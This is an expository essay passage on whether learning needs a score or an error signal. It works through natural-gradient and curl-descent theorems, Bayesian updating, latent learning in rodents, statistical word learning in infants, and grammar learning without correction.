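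Progress seems to be a useful guide. Of the players who went mainly by progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families. Only 35 per cent of those drawn to whatever they got wrong most often did so, partly because they kept going back to the random monsters. But the average weight players gave to progress was close to zero, with a wide spread, which suggests that some moved toward families where their results were changing and others moved away.

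Other studies suggest that learning progress guides exploration. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found that people stayed longer with a sequence of events when they were getting better at predicting it. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) reports that 102 children playing a hiding game preferred characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress.

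Researchers still disagree about how to define progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that measures of progress should count getting worse as well as getting better. A tennis player whose serve suddenly deteriorates has made negative progress in the ordinary sense, but probably has something to learn. Chartouny and colleagues call for new experiments to decide between the definitions.

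For now, progress in these experiments is partly a score that researchers attribute to the players. The researchers calculated it from the players' answers and found that it helped to predict their choices, but they did not identify a signal that carries it. The players in the monster game chose what to learn, but they didn't have to judge their own answers because the game did that for them.

### When self-evaluation misleads

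A learner without outside feedback could still check an answer by trying the problem several times. Suppose that a student answers a yes-or-no question five times, treats the majority answer as correct and learns from it. (Engineers have trained language models in a similar way.) If each attempt is independent and has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least three are right is

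10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The majority answer is therefore more likely to be right than a single attempt. But if each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 32 per cent of the time.

If training makes each new attempt as accurate as the last majority vote, the student who starts at 60 per cent rises to 68, then 81, then 95, while the student who starts at 40 falls to 32, then 19, then 5. Both become more consistent, so neither can tell from the votes alone whether they are becoming more accurate.

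The same student can be in both positions at once. Suppose that half the questions suit the student, who gets them right 80 per cent of the time, and the other half contain a trap that lowers this to 40 per cent. Overall accuracy starts at 60 per cent, rises to 63 after one round of training, then falls to 59 and 52 before settling at 50. The chance that two attempts at the same question agree rises from 60 per cent to 100, so the student becomes sure of every answer even though about half are wrong.

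Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a more basic problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain private sensation occurs. The diarist can check whether today's sensation is the same as yesterday's only by whether it seems the same. Whatever seems right to the diarist will then be right, and Wittgenstein concluded that we cannot talk about "right" here at all. Something is a standard only if a person can seem to meet it and still fail.

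Wittgenstein also compared checking one memory against itself to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that the news is true. Five independent attempts are a better check, because each can go wrong separately. But training on the majority makes the attempts more alike, and when all five always agree, counting them no longer helps to check the answer. Byrnes's fear circuit could have a similar problem. If its prediction of alarm sets off the alarm, the prediction comes true whether or not there is a spider.

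Self-evaluation can still affect learning, because a confidence signal can strengthen connections even if nothing ever checks it. The signal can therefore still be a computed score. Wittgenstein's point is about whether the result counts as getting something right. We can say that the student with trapped questions got worse only because we have the correct answers, which the student's own score does not include.

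One reply is that later experience can check a learner's self-evaluation. Someone who feels sure that the train leaves at 9.10 may find an empty platform and trust their memory less next time. There is evidence that feedback changes how people judge themselves. In *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence*, people practised a simple visual task with manipulated feedback. The manipulation changed how confident they were afterwards, even on a different task.

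But the feedback in that experiment was misleading, and it changed people's confidence without changing their accuracy. *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence* reports a similar effect. People rated their overall performance higher when they more often saw feedback on their successes and lower when they more often saw feedback on their failures, although their performance did not change. Experience corrects people's self-evaluation only if it gives them a fair sample of their successes and mistakes.

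Learners also influence which of their beliefs get checked. Gershman notes that people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and to avoid genetic tests. Under his formula, someone who underestimates their risk should expect a negative prediction error from learning the truth, which gives them a reason to put off finding out. (He calls this error positive at one point, but the formula makes it negative.) Similarly, a radiologist who wrongly feels sure that a spot is harmless may never order the surgery that would show the mistake.

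## Whether every learning rule can be rewritten as descent on a score

Richards and Kording argued that a system that improves through small changes must, on balance, move with the gradient. In *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) prove the stronger claim that any small change that lowers a loss is exactly a gradient step, if we measure distances between sets of weights in a suitable way. If that is right, a brain that gets better at something by any means is performing a kind of gradient descent, which might seem to settle whether learning needs a score.

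### Turning an update into a gradient step

Suppose a network has two weights. Its loss falls by 1 for each unit increase in the first weight and does not depend on the second. Gradient descent would move the weights in the direction (1, 0), but the network's learning rule raises both equally, a step of (1, 1). This is not ordinary gradient descent, because it also changes the second weight, but the loss still falls.

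The theorem guarantees that some matrix, a square table of numbers, turns the update into the downhill direction. Here a matrix with rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) does it:

1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 1

−0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0

Multiplying the downhill direction (1, 0) by the inverse matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 3), gives the update (1, 1). Mathematicians call an update of this form, a matrix times the downhill direction, natural gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent is the special case in which the matrix leaves every direction unchanged.

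For any two directions, some matrix turns one into the other, so the theorem would be trivial if it allowed every matrix. Shoji and colleagues require the matrix to be symmetric and positive definite, so it never turns a direction by 90 degrees or more. Such a matrix exists only if the update and the downhill direction overlap, and they overlap exactly when the loss is falling. We measure the overlap by multiplying the two directions entry by entry and adding the results, which here gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1.

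Shoji and colleagues build the matrix by adding two parts. In the example, the first part has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). It turns the update, (1, 1), into (1, 0) as required, but it also turns (0, 1) into (0, 0), which a positive-definite matrix cannot do. Adding the second part, with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), fixes this. The second part acts only on the component of a vector at right angles to the update, so it doesn't change the result for the update.

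The matrix also defines the new measure of distance, under which a step of (a, b) has a squared length of 1.5a² − ab + 0.5b² instead of the usual a² + b².

| Step | Ordinary length | Fall in loss per unit | New length | Fall in loss per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

Under the new measure, no direction lowers the loss faster than (1, 1). Similarly, a cyclist's quickest way down a hillside may be a path that slants across the slope, because riding straight down over the grass would be slow.

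The loss need not fall at every step. If it goes 10, 11, 9, 10, 8, 9, 7, it rises at every other step, but the average of each value and the next falls every time, from 10.5 to 10, 9.5, 9, 8.5 and 8. Shoji and colleagues apply the theorem to this kind of average. They also trained a small network to read digits with feedback alignment, a method that sends errors backward through fixed random connections instead of ones that match the forward connections. The loss sometimes rose but fell on average, and they calculated the matrix that relates the method's updates to those of backpropagation.

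### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem requires someone to have already chosen a loss that is falling, but it does not limit which loss they choose. If we treat typing speed as the loss, the typist with the strain injury is performing natural gradient descent on it. The mathematics also applies outside learning. McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux, in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, had already shown that any system with a steadily falling quantity moves according to a matrix times that quantity's gradient. One of their examples is a particle slowed by friction.

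We can also construct the matrix only after we know both the gradient and the update. If the rule had changed the second weight by −5 or by 1,000 instead of 1, another matrix would have made that update the downhill direction. Many matrices work even for the update (1, 1), including the one with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). And because the matrix may change from one step to the next, a rule could change the second weight by a different useless amount at every step and still count as gradient descent in a shifting geometry.

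When the loss rises at some steps, the score also depends on the learning rule, because the average of the present loss and the next one depends on where the rule takes the network next. Two rules that start from the same weights and have the same loss may therefore be descending different averages.

The result also has technical limits. The matrix entries grow without bound as the update approaches a right angle to the gradient, where learning stops. For a rule that moves in separate steps, the result holds only if the steps are small enough. Shoji and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that every sequence of updates that improves the score overall has this form.

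They conclude that their results support the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. This seems right if it means that every small improvement overlaps with the gradient. But it doesn't follow that anything in the learner represents the gradient, and they say that they are not offering a learning rule that a brain could use.

### A network with one weight reversed

*Curl Descent* (Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic, 2025) studies networks in which some connections learn with the wrong sign. The motivation comes from the brain, where the same activity strengthens some connections and weakens others, and some neurons excite the cells they connect to while others inhibit them. A connection might therefore receive good information about the gradient and still change in the wrong direction.

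The smallest such network is a chain with an input of 1, a middle unit and an output. Its two weights are w₁ and w₂, so the output is w₁w₂. Let the target be 1 and the loss half the squared error. Gradient descent would change w₁ at a rate of w₂ times the error and w₂ at a rate of w₁ times the error. Ninou and colleagues reverse the sign for the second weight:

w₁′ = w₂(1 − w₁w₂)

w₂′ = −w₁(1 − w₁w₂)

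The marks stand for rates of change, as if the network learned in extremely small steps.

No function has these changes as its plain gradient. If one did, the effect of w₂ on the change in w₁ would equal the effect of w₁ on the change in w₂, since both would measure how the same function curves. Near zero, raising w₂ by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the rate of change of w₁, but raising w₁ by 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from the rate of change of w₂. In their proof, Ninou and colleagues extend this test to larger networks in which some connections follow the normal rule and others the reversed one.

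The reversed network does keep one quantity fixed. The sum w₁² + w₂² changes at a rate of 2w₁w₁′ + 2w₂w₂′, and the two terms cancel. On a graph with the two weights as its axes, the network therefore moves round a circle centred on zero. From (1.4, 0.5), where the sum is 2.21, it goes clockwise through these points:

| w₁ | w₂ | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.045 |
| 1.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
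| 1.05 | −1.05 | −1.1 | 2.2 |
| 0 | −1.49 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.80 | −1.26 | 1.00 | 0 |

The network starts with a small error, becomes far worse and then solves the task perfectly. Gradient descent from the same start would have gone straight to a nearby solution at about (1.47, 0.68). In the reversed network, the loss changes at a rate of error² × (w₁² − w₂²), so it rises when the first weight is larger in magnitude and falls when the second is. Half of the solutions are therefore unstable, and a network that starts near one moves away from it.

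Some starting points never lead to a solution. The largest output on a circle is half the sum of the squared weights, so if that sum is below 2, the output can never reach 1 and the weights circle forever. (Ninou and colleagues put the dividing value at 1 for this case, but the sum is conserved, so the value is 2.) From (1, 0.5), for example, the loss oscillates between about 0.07 and 1.32. This holds exactly only for infinitely small steps, because with larger ones the weights spiral slowly outward.

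No score can improve steadily along such a circle, because the network returns to the weights it had before and so to the same score. Averaging the score over a window does not help, because the average repeats as well.

Yet the reversed rule can beat gradient descent. Starting from (1.2, −1.2), gradient descent takes both weights toward zero, where the slopes vanish and the loss stays at 0.5. The reversed network goes to about (−0.64, −1.57), where the loss is zero. Ninou and colleagues found a similar advantage in networks with 100 inputs and 10 hidden units, where reversing just one of the 1,010 weights sped up learning over a broad range of conditions.

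In large networks, the outcome depends on which connections learn in reverse. When these lead into the hidden layer, the solutions become unstable once there are more than about 0.3 inputs per hidden unit, and the weights then change chaotically. When they lead from the hidden layer to the output, the solutions can remain stable with up to half the connections reversed. Even past that point, the simulated networks often found other weights with a low error. This evidence comes from small tasks in which one network learned to imitate another, and Ninou and colleagues say more complex tasks need further tests.

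### How both results can be true

Shoji and colleagues write feedback alignment as natural gradient descent, while Ninou and colleagues point out that it is generally not the gradient of any function. These claims are compatible, because a rule can lower a loss without following the plain gradient of that loss or of any other function.

The reversed network fits the same pattern for some starting points. At (1.4, 0.5), the downhill direction for the loss is (0.15, 0.42) and the update is (0.15, −0.42). The matrix that relates them reverses the sign of the second entry, so it is not positive definite, and the loss is rising at that point. But the network still reaches a solution. An observer could score it by the share of the arc it has left to travel, which decreases throughout, and by the theorem a suitable matrix would then exist.

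| Network | Plain gradient of some score? | Reshaped gradient of some score? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither weight reversed | Yes | Yes |
| Second weight reversed, sum of squares above 2 | No | Yes |
| Second weight reversed, sum of squares below 2 | No | No |

Similarly, if any learning rule changes the weights continuously and keeps them within bounds, then some score falls wherever the weights cannot return, or come arbitrarily close to returning, to where they were. So not every rule descends a score, but the exceptions all involve some kind of cycling. Ninou and colleagues didn't see such cycling in their larger simulations, at least while only a minority of the output connections learned in reverse, but they cannot rule it out.

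Which learning rules count as exceptions also depends on what qualifies as a score. *Endogenous Regime Switching Driven by Scalar-Irreducible Learning Dynamics* (Ran, 2026) sorts learning rules by whether some score orders all of their changes, and argues that most existing machine learning has such a score. But Ran requires only that the score never get worse. Taken literally, this gives every rule a score, even one that cycles forever, because a constant never gets worse. A useful definition has to require that the score improves while the weights are changing.

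Ran also describes a game in which one player adjusts x to make the product xy small while another adjusts y to make it large. The values of x and y circle endlessly, although a single function determines every move. The reversed network is a game of this kind, because its first weight always changes in the direction that lowers the loss and its second in the direction that raises it. Ninou and colleagues therefore call neurons with reversed rules adversarial.

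An error signal can therefore control all of a network's learning even when no score improves. In the reversed network, switching the target from 1 to 0 changes how both weights are updated, so the network computes an error by the test for a computed score. The Hebbian connection was the opposite case, because it had an attributed score but computed no error. Finding a score that fits a learner's changes does not show that the learner contains an error signal, or vice versa.

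### Revising beliefs without consulting a score

People also learn by revising their beliefs. Suppose a mushroom picker thinks that 20 in every 100 mushrooms of a certain shape are poisonous, and that 18 of those 20 turn blue when cut, as do 24 of the 80 safe ones. She cuts a mushroom of this shape and it turns blue. Of the 42 that would turn blue, 18 are poisonous, so her confidence that this one is poisonous should rise from 20 to 43 per cent.

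This is Bayesian updating, or conditionalisation. The picker discards the possibilities that the evidence rules out and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. She doesn't rate her beliefs at any step or check whether a change has improved them.

Even so, Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, prove that no other way of updating has as high an expected accuracy. One way to measure accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between her confidence that the mushroom is poisonous and the truth, counted as 1 if it is poisonous and 0 if it is safe. Lower scores are better. After the mushroom turns blue, she can calculate the expected score for each level of confidence she might adopt.

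| New confidence | Expected squared error | Expected error without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The squared error is lowest at 0.43, the Bayesian answer. Without squaring, the error would be lowest if she became certain that the mushroom was safe. The theorem therefore requires scores to be strictly proper. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) describes a score as strictly proper if the expected accuracy calculated from any set of probabilities is highest for that same set. Squared error is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic loss that engineers use for next-word prediction.

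The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the other conditions. The learner must know beforehand which pieces of evidence she might receive, and that she will learn exactly one of them. She must also judge plans by their average error, since learners who give extra weight to the worst outcomes should plan to update differently. If the picker plans to conditionalise on whichever colour she sees, she expects a squared error of 0.12, compared with 0.16 if she plans to stay at 20 per cent.

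This accuracy is only what the picker expects given her beliefs. If she has confused two species, and the ones that turn blue are the safe ones, the plan still maximizes her expected accuracy but makes her less accurate. Ray Briggs and Richard Pettigrew later proved a version that doesn't rely on the learner's expectations. If someone plans to update in any other way, some alternative combination of starting beliefs and plan would have been more accurate overall, whatever the truth is.

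Accuracy is therefore an attributed score for Bayesian updating. It is better than most such scores because it gives a reason to update this way and applies to both mushrooms and medical tests. But it is not evidence that people who update correctly calculate their expected accuracy, since they can update correctly just by counting the mushrooms that turn blue.

### When an attributed score explains something

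An observer can almost always find some score, so finding one is weak evidence about how a learner works. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows how the same number can be informative in one use but not in another. He writes gradient descent, natural selection and Bayesian updating as the sum of a push toward better performance, reshaped by a matrix, and terms for bias and noise. He states that this law is notation and not an empirical hypothesis.

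In Frank's version of Bayesian updating, beliefs compete like organisms. The picker's belief that the mushroom is poisonous grew from 20 to 43 per cent, so its "fitness" was 43 / 20, or about 2.1. Fitness calculated this way always accounts for the change, because it is derived from the change. But we could also have calculated it before the picker revised her belief. Of the poisonous mushrooms, 90 per cent turn blue, compared with 42 per cent of all the mushrooms, and 90 / 42 is also about 2.1. That figure would have been a prediction of how much her belief would grow, and it could have been wrong.

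A score we attribute to a learning rule should therefore need fewer assumptions than a plain statement of the rule. The natural-gradient matrix usually fails this requirement when we fit it to a single update, because an update to 1,000 weights has only 1,000 numbers, while a symmetric 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has 500,500 that we can choose independently. The share of the arc left to travel in the reversed network also fails, because we can't calculate it without first knowing where the rule will take the weights.

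The score should also predict what the learner will do under new conditions. We can test the matrix from the two-weight example by holding it fixed and changing the task. If only the second weight now matters, the downhill direction becomes (0, 1), and the inverse matrix predicts an update of (1, 3). If the network changes its weights in that ratio, we have learned something about its geometry. If it changes them by (0, 1) instead, we could fit another matrix, but we would have learned only that the first one was wrong.

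A matrix is more convincing when we can measure it independently. If a brain learns from random variations in activity, for example, a physiologist could measure each neuron's variance before learning starts and predict the direction in which the step will be skewed. Frank points out that in natural selection, too, the matrix comes from the population's existing variation. If animals vary a lot in leg length but hardly at all in eye size, selection can change leg length much faster than eye size.

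Some of the scores for local rules do well on this test. Oja's rule increases a cell's output variance, and this score can be used to predict which input the cell will come to favour if the input variances change. The rescaled loss of a predictive-coding chain gives the correct changes in both weights from one formula.

Whether a learning rule follows the gradient of a score can depend on how the circuit is wired. Ninou and colleagues analysed Hebbian learning in circuits with excitatory and inhibitory neurons and found that it generally isn't the plain gradient of any function. But to a good approximation it does follow a gradient in one common arrangement, where outside input reaches only the excitatory neurons and these connect to each other only through inhibitory ones. The score rises when the excitatory neurons capture variation in the input and falls when they capture the same variation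 twice. This account can be tested against anatomy, because connections from the input to the inhibitory neurons would bring back changes that no gradient can produce.

Maximising expected accuracy also leads to a different prediction when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose the picker cuts her mushroom at dusk and ends up 70 per cent sure that it turned blue. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that she should keep her confidence that it is poisonous given each colour and take the weighted average, which gives 0.7 × 43 per cent plus 0.3 × 3.4 per cent, or about 31 per cent. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew instead choose the beliefs with the best expected accuracy among those that fit the new evidence. With the Brier score, this gives 32 per cent. The totals are close, but the second method would also make her certain that the mushroom was safe if it had not turned blue, although a glimpse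 in bad light gave her no reason to be. The philosopher Ben Levinstein considers the conflict with Jeffrey's rule a reason to reject the Brier score. Whether or not he is right, observing how people revise their beliefs in such cases could distinguish the two proposals, which would be impossible if the score only restated the rule.

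## Whether people and animals learn from exposure alone

Experimenters can take away rewards, corrections and instructions and see whether learning stops, instead of looking for a score that fits what a learner does. People and animals often keep learning.

### Rats in a maze without food

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats into a maze with 14 choice points, once a day. One group always found food at the end and made fewer wrong turns as the days passed. Another group never found food and improved much less. A third group found food only from the eleventh day on. Until then they made about as many errors as the rats that never found food, but soon afterward they made about as few as the rats that always had. They had evidently learned the maze while wandering around it, which psychologists call latent learning, and the food gave them a reason to use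 what they knew.

Food cannot have taught the rats anything before they found it, but other things, such as getting out of the maze, can also be rewarding. Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt later controlled for this. Their rats ran through a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. The rats were neither hungry nor thirsty, and whichever arm they took, they then went to a cage with other rats. Later the researchers made some of them hungry and others thirsty. On the first run after that, the hungry rats tended to go left and the thirsty ones right. Company may have rewarded the rats for running, but it could not have taught them which arm had the food, because both arms led to the cage with other rats.

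Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and counted it as an error to say that such experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. This seems fair, since exploring might itself be rewarding. Mice do a lot of it, even when they get nothing for it. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, gave 20 mice free access for a night to a dark labyrinth with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. Ten thirsty mice could get water at one dead end, while the other ten had all they needed in their cage and got nothing in the labyrinth. The thirsty mice spent 47 per cent of their time in the labyrinth and the others 44 per cent, excluding one mouse that barely went in.

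The thirsty mice needed only about ten drinks to learn a route with six correct turns. In a similar experiment, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, used computer models to estimate when mice learned, and concluded that much of the learning happened before the first reward. Mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus also learned the task, but they started later because they explored less efficiently. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* reports that mice learned the shortest escape route to a shelter while exploring, before anything had threatened them, though they did not always take it.

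How animals explore also affects how well they learn. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, discuss an older experiment in which some rats explored a maze until they reached the place where food would later appear. The experimenters let other rats explore for as long, then took them out wherever they were. The first group later learned the route to the food fastest. The second group still did better than rats that had never seen the maze, although being taken out could not have rewarded them for reaching any particular place.

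Menezes and colleagues reproduce these differences with a model that learns how often each place leads to every other. Suppose a learner walks from A to B to C, and a visit counts for 10 per cent less with each step of delay. At B, the learner initially expects no visits to C. When it reaches C, this expectation is 0.9 too low, and with a learning rate of one half it rises to 0.45. On the next walk, the expectation at A rises to about 0.20, because A leads to B and the learner now associates B with C. After many walks, the expectations settle at 0.81 for A and 0.9 for B. If food worth 5 then appears at C, the learner can multiply these numbers by 5 to find that A is worth about 4 and B is worth 4.5, without walking the route again.

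This learner needs no reward to find its way around, but it computes a prediction error at every step. An animal whose brain only strengthened links between successive places could also learn the layout. Latent learning therefore shows that animals can learn without a food reward, but it leaves open whether they use an error signal.

### Words in a stream of syllables

Infants learn from exposure even when they have nothing to explore. In *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants* (1996), Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played 24 infants two minutes of synthesised speech consisting of four made-up words, such as "bidaku" and "padoti", in random order, with no pauses or changes of pitch. People often run their words together in everyday speech too, so infants have to find out where one word ends and the next begins.

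The only clue in the recording was how reliably one syllable followed another. Researchers call this the transitional probability:

transitional probability = number of times the pair occurs / number of times its first syllable occurs

Each word came up about 45 times. The syllable "da" occurred only in "bidaku", so "ku" followed it every time, a probability of 1. But "ku" ended the word, and any of the other three words could come next, so "pa", the first syllable of "padoti", followed "ku" only about 15 times out of 45, a probability of 0.33.

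In the test, a syllable string played for as long as the infant looked at a blinking light. The infants listened to the words for an average of 7.97 seconds, and to the same syllables in a new order for 8.85 seconds. Another 24 infants took a harder test that compared words with "part-words", which joined the end of one word to the beginning of another. They listened to words for 6.77 seconds and to part-words for 7.60 seconds. Infants often attend longer to what is new to them, so they had probably picked out the words. Each difference is less than a second, but dozens of later experiments support the finding. Aslin reports in *Statistical learning* (2017) that people learn similar patterns in tones and pictures, and that rats can learn them in speech.

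These infants might have told words from part-words by counting, because they had heard each word about three times as often as each part-word. A follow-up ruled this out by making two of the words twice as common as the others, so that a part-word joining the two common words came up as often as a whole rare word. Infants still told the rare words from these part-words. Each syllable in a rare word always led to the next, while the transitional probability at the join in the part-word was only 0.5.

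This is evidence against the simplest Hebbian explanation. If a connection strengthened by a fixed amount whenever one syllable followed another, the pair at the join would end up as strongly connected as a pair inside the rare word. The following rule, which applies whenever the first syllable of a pair occurs, does better:

change = η × (outcome − present strength)

The outcome is 1 if the second syllable follows and 0 if it doesn't. The connection's strength then tends toward the transitional probability, which is 1 inside the word and 0.5 at the boundary between words.

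The part in brackets looks like a prediction error, but separate strengthening and decay could give the same result without any signal representing the difference, as with Oja's rule. Aslin also reviews models in which learners store whole chunks of what they hear and never calculate transitional probabilities.

The infant experiments exclude an external score, because nobody rewarded the infants for finding words or told them when they were wrong. The experiments do not show whether the infants' brains predicted the next syllable and corrected themselves, or just formed associations. Either way, the learning does not seem to require effort. According to *Sleeping neonates track transitional probabilities in speech*, newborns pick up these statistics while asleep, although they remember only the first syllable of each word.

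### What unrewarded mice learned to see

Listening times and wrong turns show that a learner has changed, but not how its brain has changed. In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) recorded 20,547 to 89,577 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice. With their heads fixed in place, the mice ran on a ball to move through virtual corridors 4 metres long. In a typical pair, one corridor's walls showed part of a photograph of leaves and the other's showed a pattern of circles.

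One group of mice could get water in one of the two corridors after a sound that came at a random point. After about two weeks, they licked in anticipation only in that corridor. A second group, which was not thirsty, ran through the same corridors for a similar time but never got water there. A third group saw only striped walls.

After training, many more neurons in the medial visual areas, which lie toward the middle of the brain, responded differently to the leaves and the circles. The increase was similar in the rewarded and unrewarded mice, but it did not occur in the mice that had seen only stripes. Many earlier studies had found that visual neurons changed as performance improved, and had concluded that learning the task caused the changes. Zhong and colleagues saw the same correlation in their rewarded mice, but most of the changes also occurred in mice that had no task.

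The result held for finer distinctions. The researchers added a corridor with a different part of the leaf photograph and no water. The rewarded mice licked there at first, but stopped after about another week of training. By then, more neurons in the medial areas distinguished the two leaf corridors. The same neural change occurred in the unrewarded mice, which had never received a reward in either corridor. This suggests that visual neurons can change even when the change doesn't help a mouse get water.

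The mice had also learned something about what leaves look like, and not just a sequence of places. When they first entered the new leaf corridor, the neurons did not fire in the same order as in the old one. But the overall activity still resembled the response to leaves more than the response to circles. (This was true even of mice that had not been through the training, so some of the resemblance came from the pictures themselves.)

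One signal did depend on reward. In the anterior visual areas of the rewarded mice, a group of neurons became active in the corridor with water and stopped firing when the water arrived. Their activity began to rise several seconds before the first lick, so it didn't simply reflect licking. It was also higher in the new leaf corridor when a mouse licked by mistake than when it didn't lick. Zhong and colleagues interpret this activity as a prediction of reward. A brain could use such a prediction to calculate a reward prediction error, which is a different signal.

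To find out whether unrewarded experience helps later learning, Zhong and colleagues trained another 23 mice on a simpler version of the task. Eleven had already spent ten days running through the same corridors without rewards, seven had spent ten days in striped corridors, and five had no experience of virtual corridors. On the first day that the mice had to lick for water, the last two groups did not learn to tell the corridors apart. The mice that already knew these corridors generally learned much faster, and one of them stopped licking in the wrong corridor after about ten trials. By the fifth day, all three groups did well.

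The mice that saw stripes had as much practice at running as the group of eleven, so getting used to the equipment does not explain the difference. But the groups were small, and exposure made the mice learn faster without improving their final performance. Zhong and colleagues also did not block the changes in the medial areas, so the study does not show whether the faster learning depended on them.

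A computer simulation suggests why such a head start could be useful. In *Reinforcement Learning on Slow Features of High-Dimensional Input Streams* (Legenstein, Wilbert and Wiskott, 2010), a virtual fish has to find a target using images of 24,025 pixels. One network first learns from many scenes, without any reward, to reduce each image to at most 64 features. A second, smaller network then learns from rewards how to steer. It learns about as fast as it would if programmers had given it a short description of the scene, and in a task based on a rat experiment, it learns at a speed comparable to the rats'.

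However, the first network does have a score. It learns features that change as slowly as possible, measured by the average squared change from one moment to the next. A feature that alternates between 1 and −1 scores 4, while one that repeats 1, 1, −1, −1 scores 2, which is better. Each feature must vary by a fixed amount overall, because otherwise one that never changed would score best. Nobody labels the scenes, but the researchers choose slowness as the objective.

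The mouse cortex might have an objective like this, learn by correcting its predictions, or follow a simple rule at each connection. Zhong and colleagues suggest testing several such theories next, but their recordings do not distinguish between them.

### Language without correction

Children have to learn grammar as well as where words begin and end. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found in 1970 that parents rarely corrected their children's grammar. In recordings of three children and their families, the parents mostly responded to whether a sentence was true. When a girl called Eve said of her mother, "He a girl", her mother agreed. When a boy called Adam said in grammatical English that a Walt Disney programme was on Tuesday, he was told it was on another day. If children learned grammar from their parents' approval, responses like these would teach them to keep ungrammatical forms and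 drop grammatical ones.

Parents may still give some help without meaning to. Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark found in 2003 that adults often correct a young child's mistakes by rephrasing what the child has just said, and that they rephrase incorrect sentences more often than correct ones. A child who notices how the adult's version differs gets a kind of correction, but has to work out that it is one, since adults also rephrase things for other reasons.

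A theorem that the computer scientist E. Mark Gold published in 1967 suggests that the lack of correction matters. In a simple example, every language has only one word, "ha". The longest sentence is "ha" in the first language, "ha ha" in the second, and so on, and one further language allows sentences of any length. A learner hears only correct sentences and has to work out which language it is. If the learner guesses the unlimited language when the real limit is three words, no sentence will ever show that the guess is wrong. But a learner who always guesses the smallest language that fits the sentences so far will never arrive at the unlimited one.

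Gold proved that no strategy can succeed for every language in such a family and every order of sentences. A strategy can succeed for all of them if someone also tells the learner which sentences are wrong. The learner can assume that sentences have no length limit until they hear that one is too long, and then choose the smallest language that fits.

Linguists have often taken this to mean that children must be born knowing a great deal about what languages are like. That would solve the problem, because the theorem does not apply if the family of possible languages is small enough. But Gold also set a very high standard, requiring his learner to identify the language exactly without assuming anything about how often people use different sentences. Suppose that speakers of the unlimited language use more than three words in half of their sentences. The chance that 20 independently chosen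 sentences would all have three words or fewer is then about one in a million. A learner who hears 20 such sentences can reasonably conclude, without being told, that there is a limit.

Failed predictions can serve as indirect negative evidence. A child who thinks that the past tense of "go" is "goed" will expect to hear it, but will keep hearing "went" instead. Adults seem to use similar evidence. Aslin describes experiments in which people listened to several hundred sentences of an invented language. They accepted new sentences that followed its rules, so they had not just memorised what they heard. But if one word could have been expected to come before another and over many sentences never did, they judged that combination to be wrong.

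This answers the claim that learners need a teacher to discover what is not allowed, but it does not prove that children compute prediction errors. Each time a child hears "went", the connection between that word and its meaning might get stronger, until "went" comes to mind before "goed" does. The child would then stop saying "goed" without the brain ever having registered it as a mistake. People who judge a missing combination to be wrong might also just find it unfamiliar, although that alone would not explain why they accept other new combinations.

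### Where exposure falls short

People do not learn everything that exposure could teach them. Aslin reports that when the made-up words in a stream of speech changed halfway through, adults learned the first set but not the second. A single change of voice at the same point did not help them learn the second set. Attention also limits what people take in, and infants tend to look away from things that are too simple or too complicated to learn from.

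Some categories are hard to learn without feedback. In 1999 Gregory Ashby, Sarah Queller and Patricia Berretty asked people to sort lines of different lengths and angles into two categories. People could find the categories without feedback if only one feature mattered. When they had to combine length and angle, people without feedback kept sorting by one feature, while people who got feedback could learn to use both.

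Someone could get stuck on a rule that is only partly right. Suppose that length and angle both range evenly from 0 to 10, and that a line belongs to category A if its length is the larger number. Someone who puts every line longer than 5 in category A will be right 75 per cent of the time. Their rule is simple and gives a definite answer for every line, so without feedback they have no reason to suspect that a quarter of their answers are wrong. A suitable computer program could still find such categories without labels if the lines formed two separate clusters. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people look for categories, and doesn't show that the task is impossible without a teacher.

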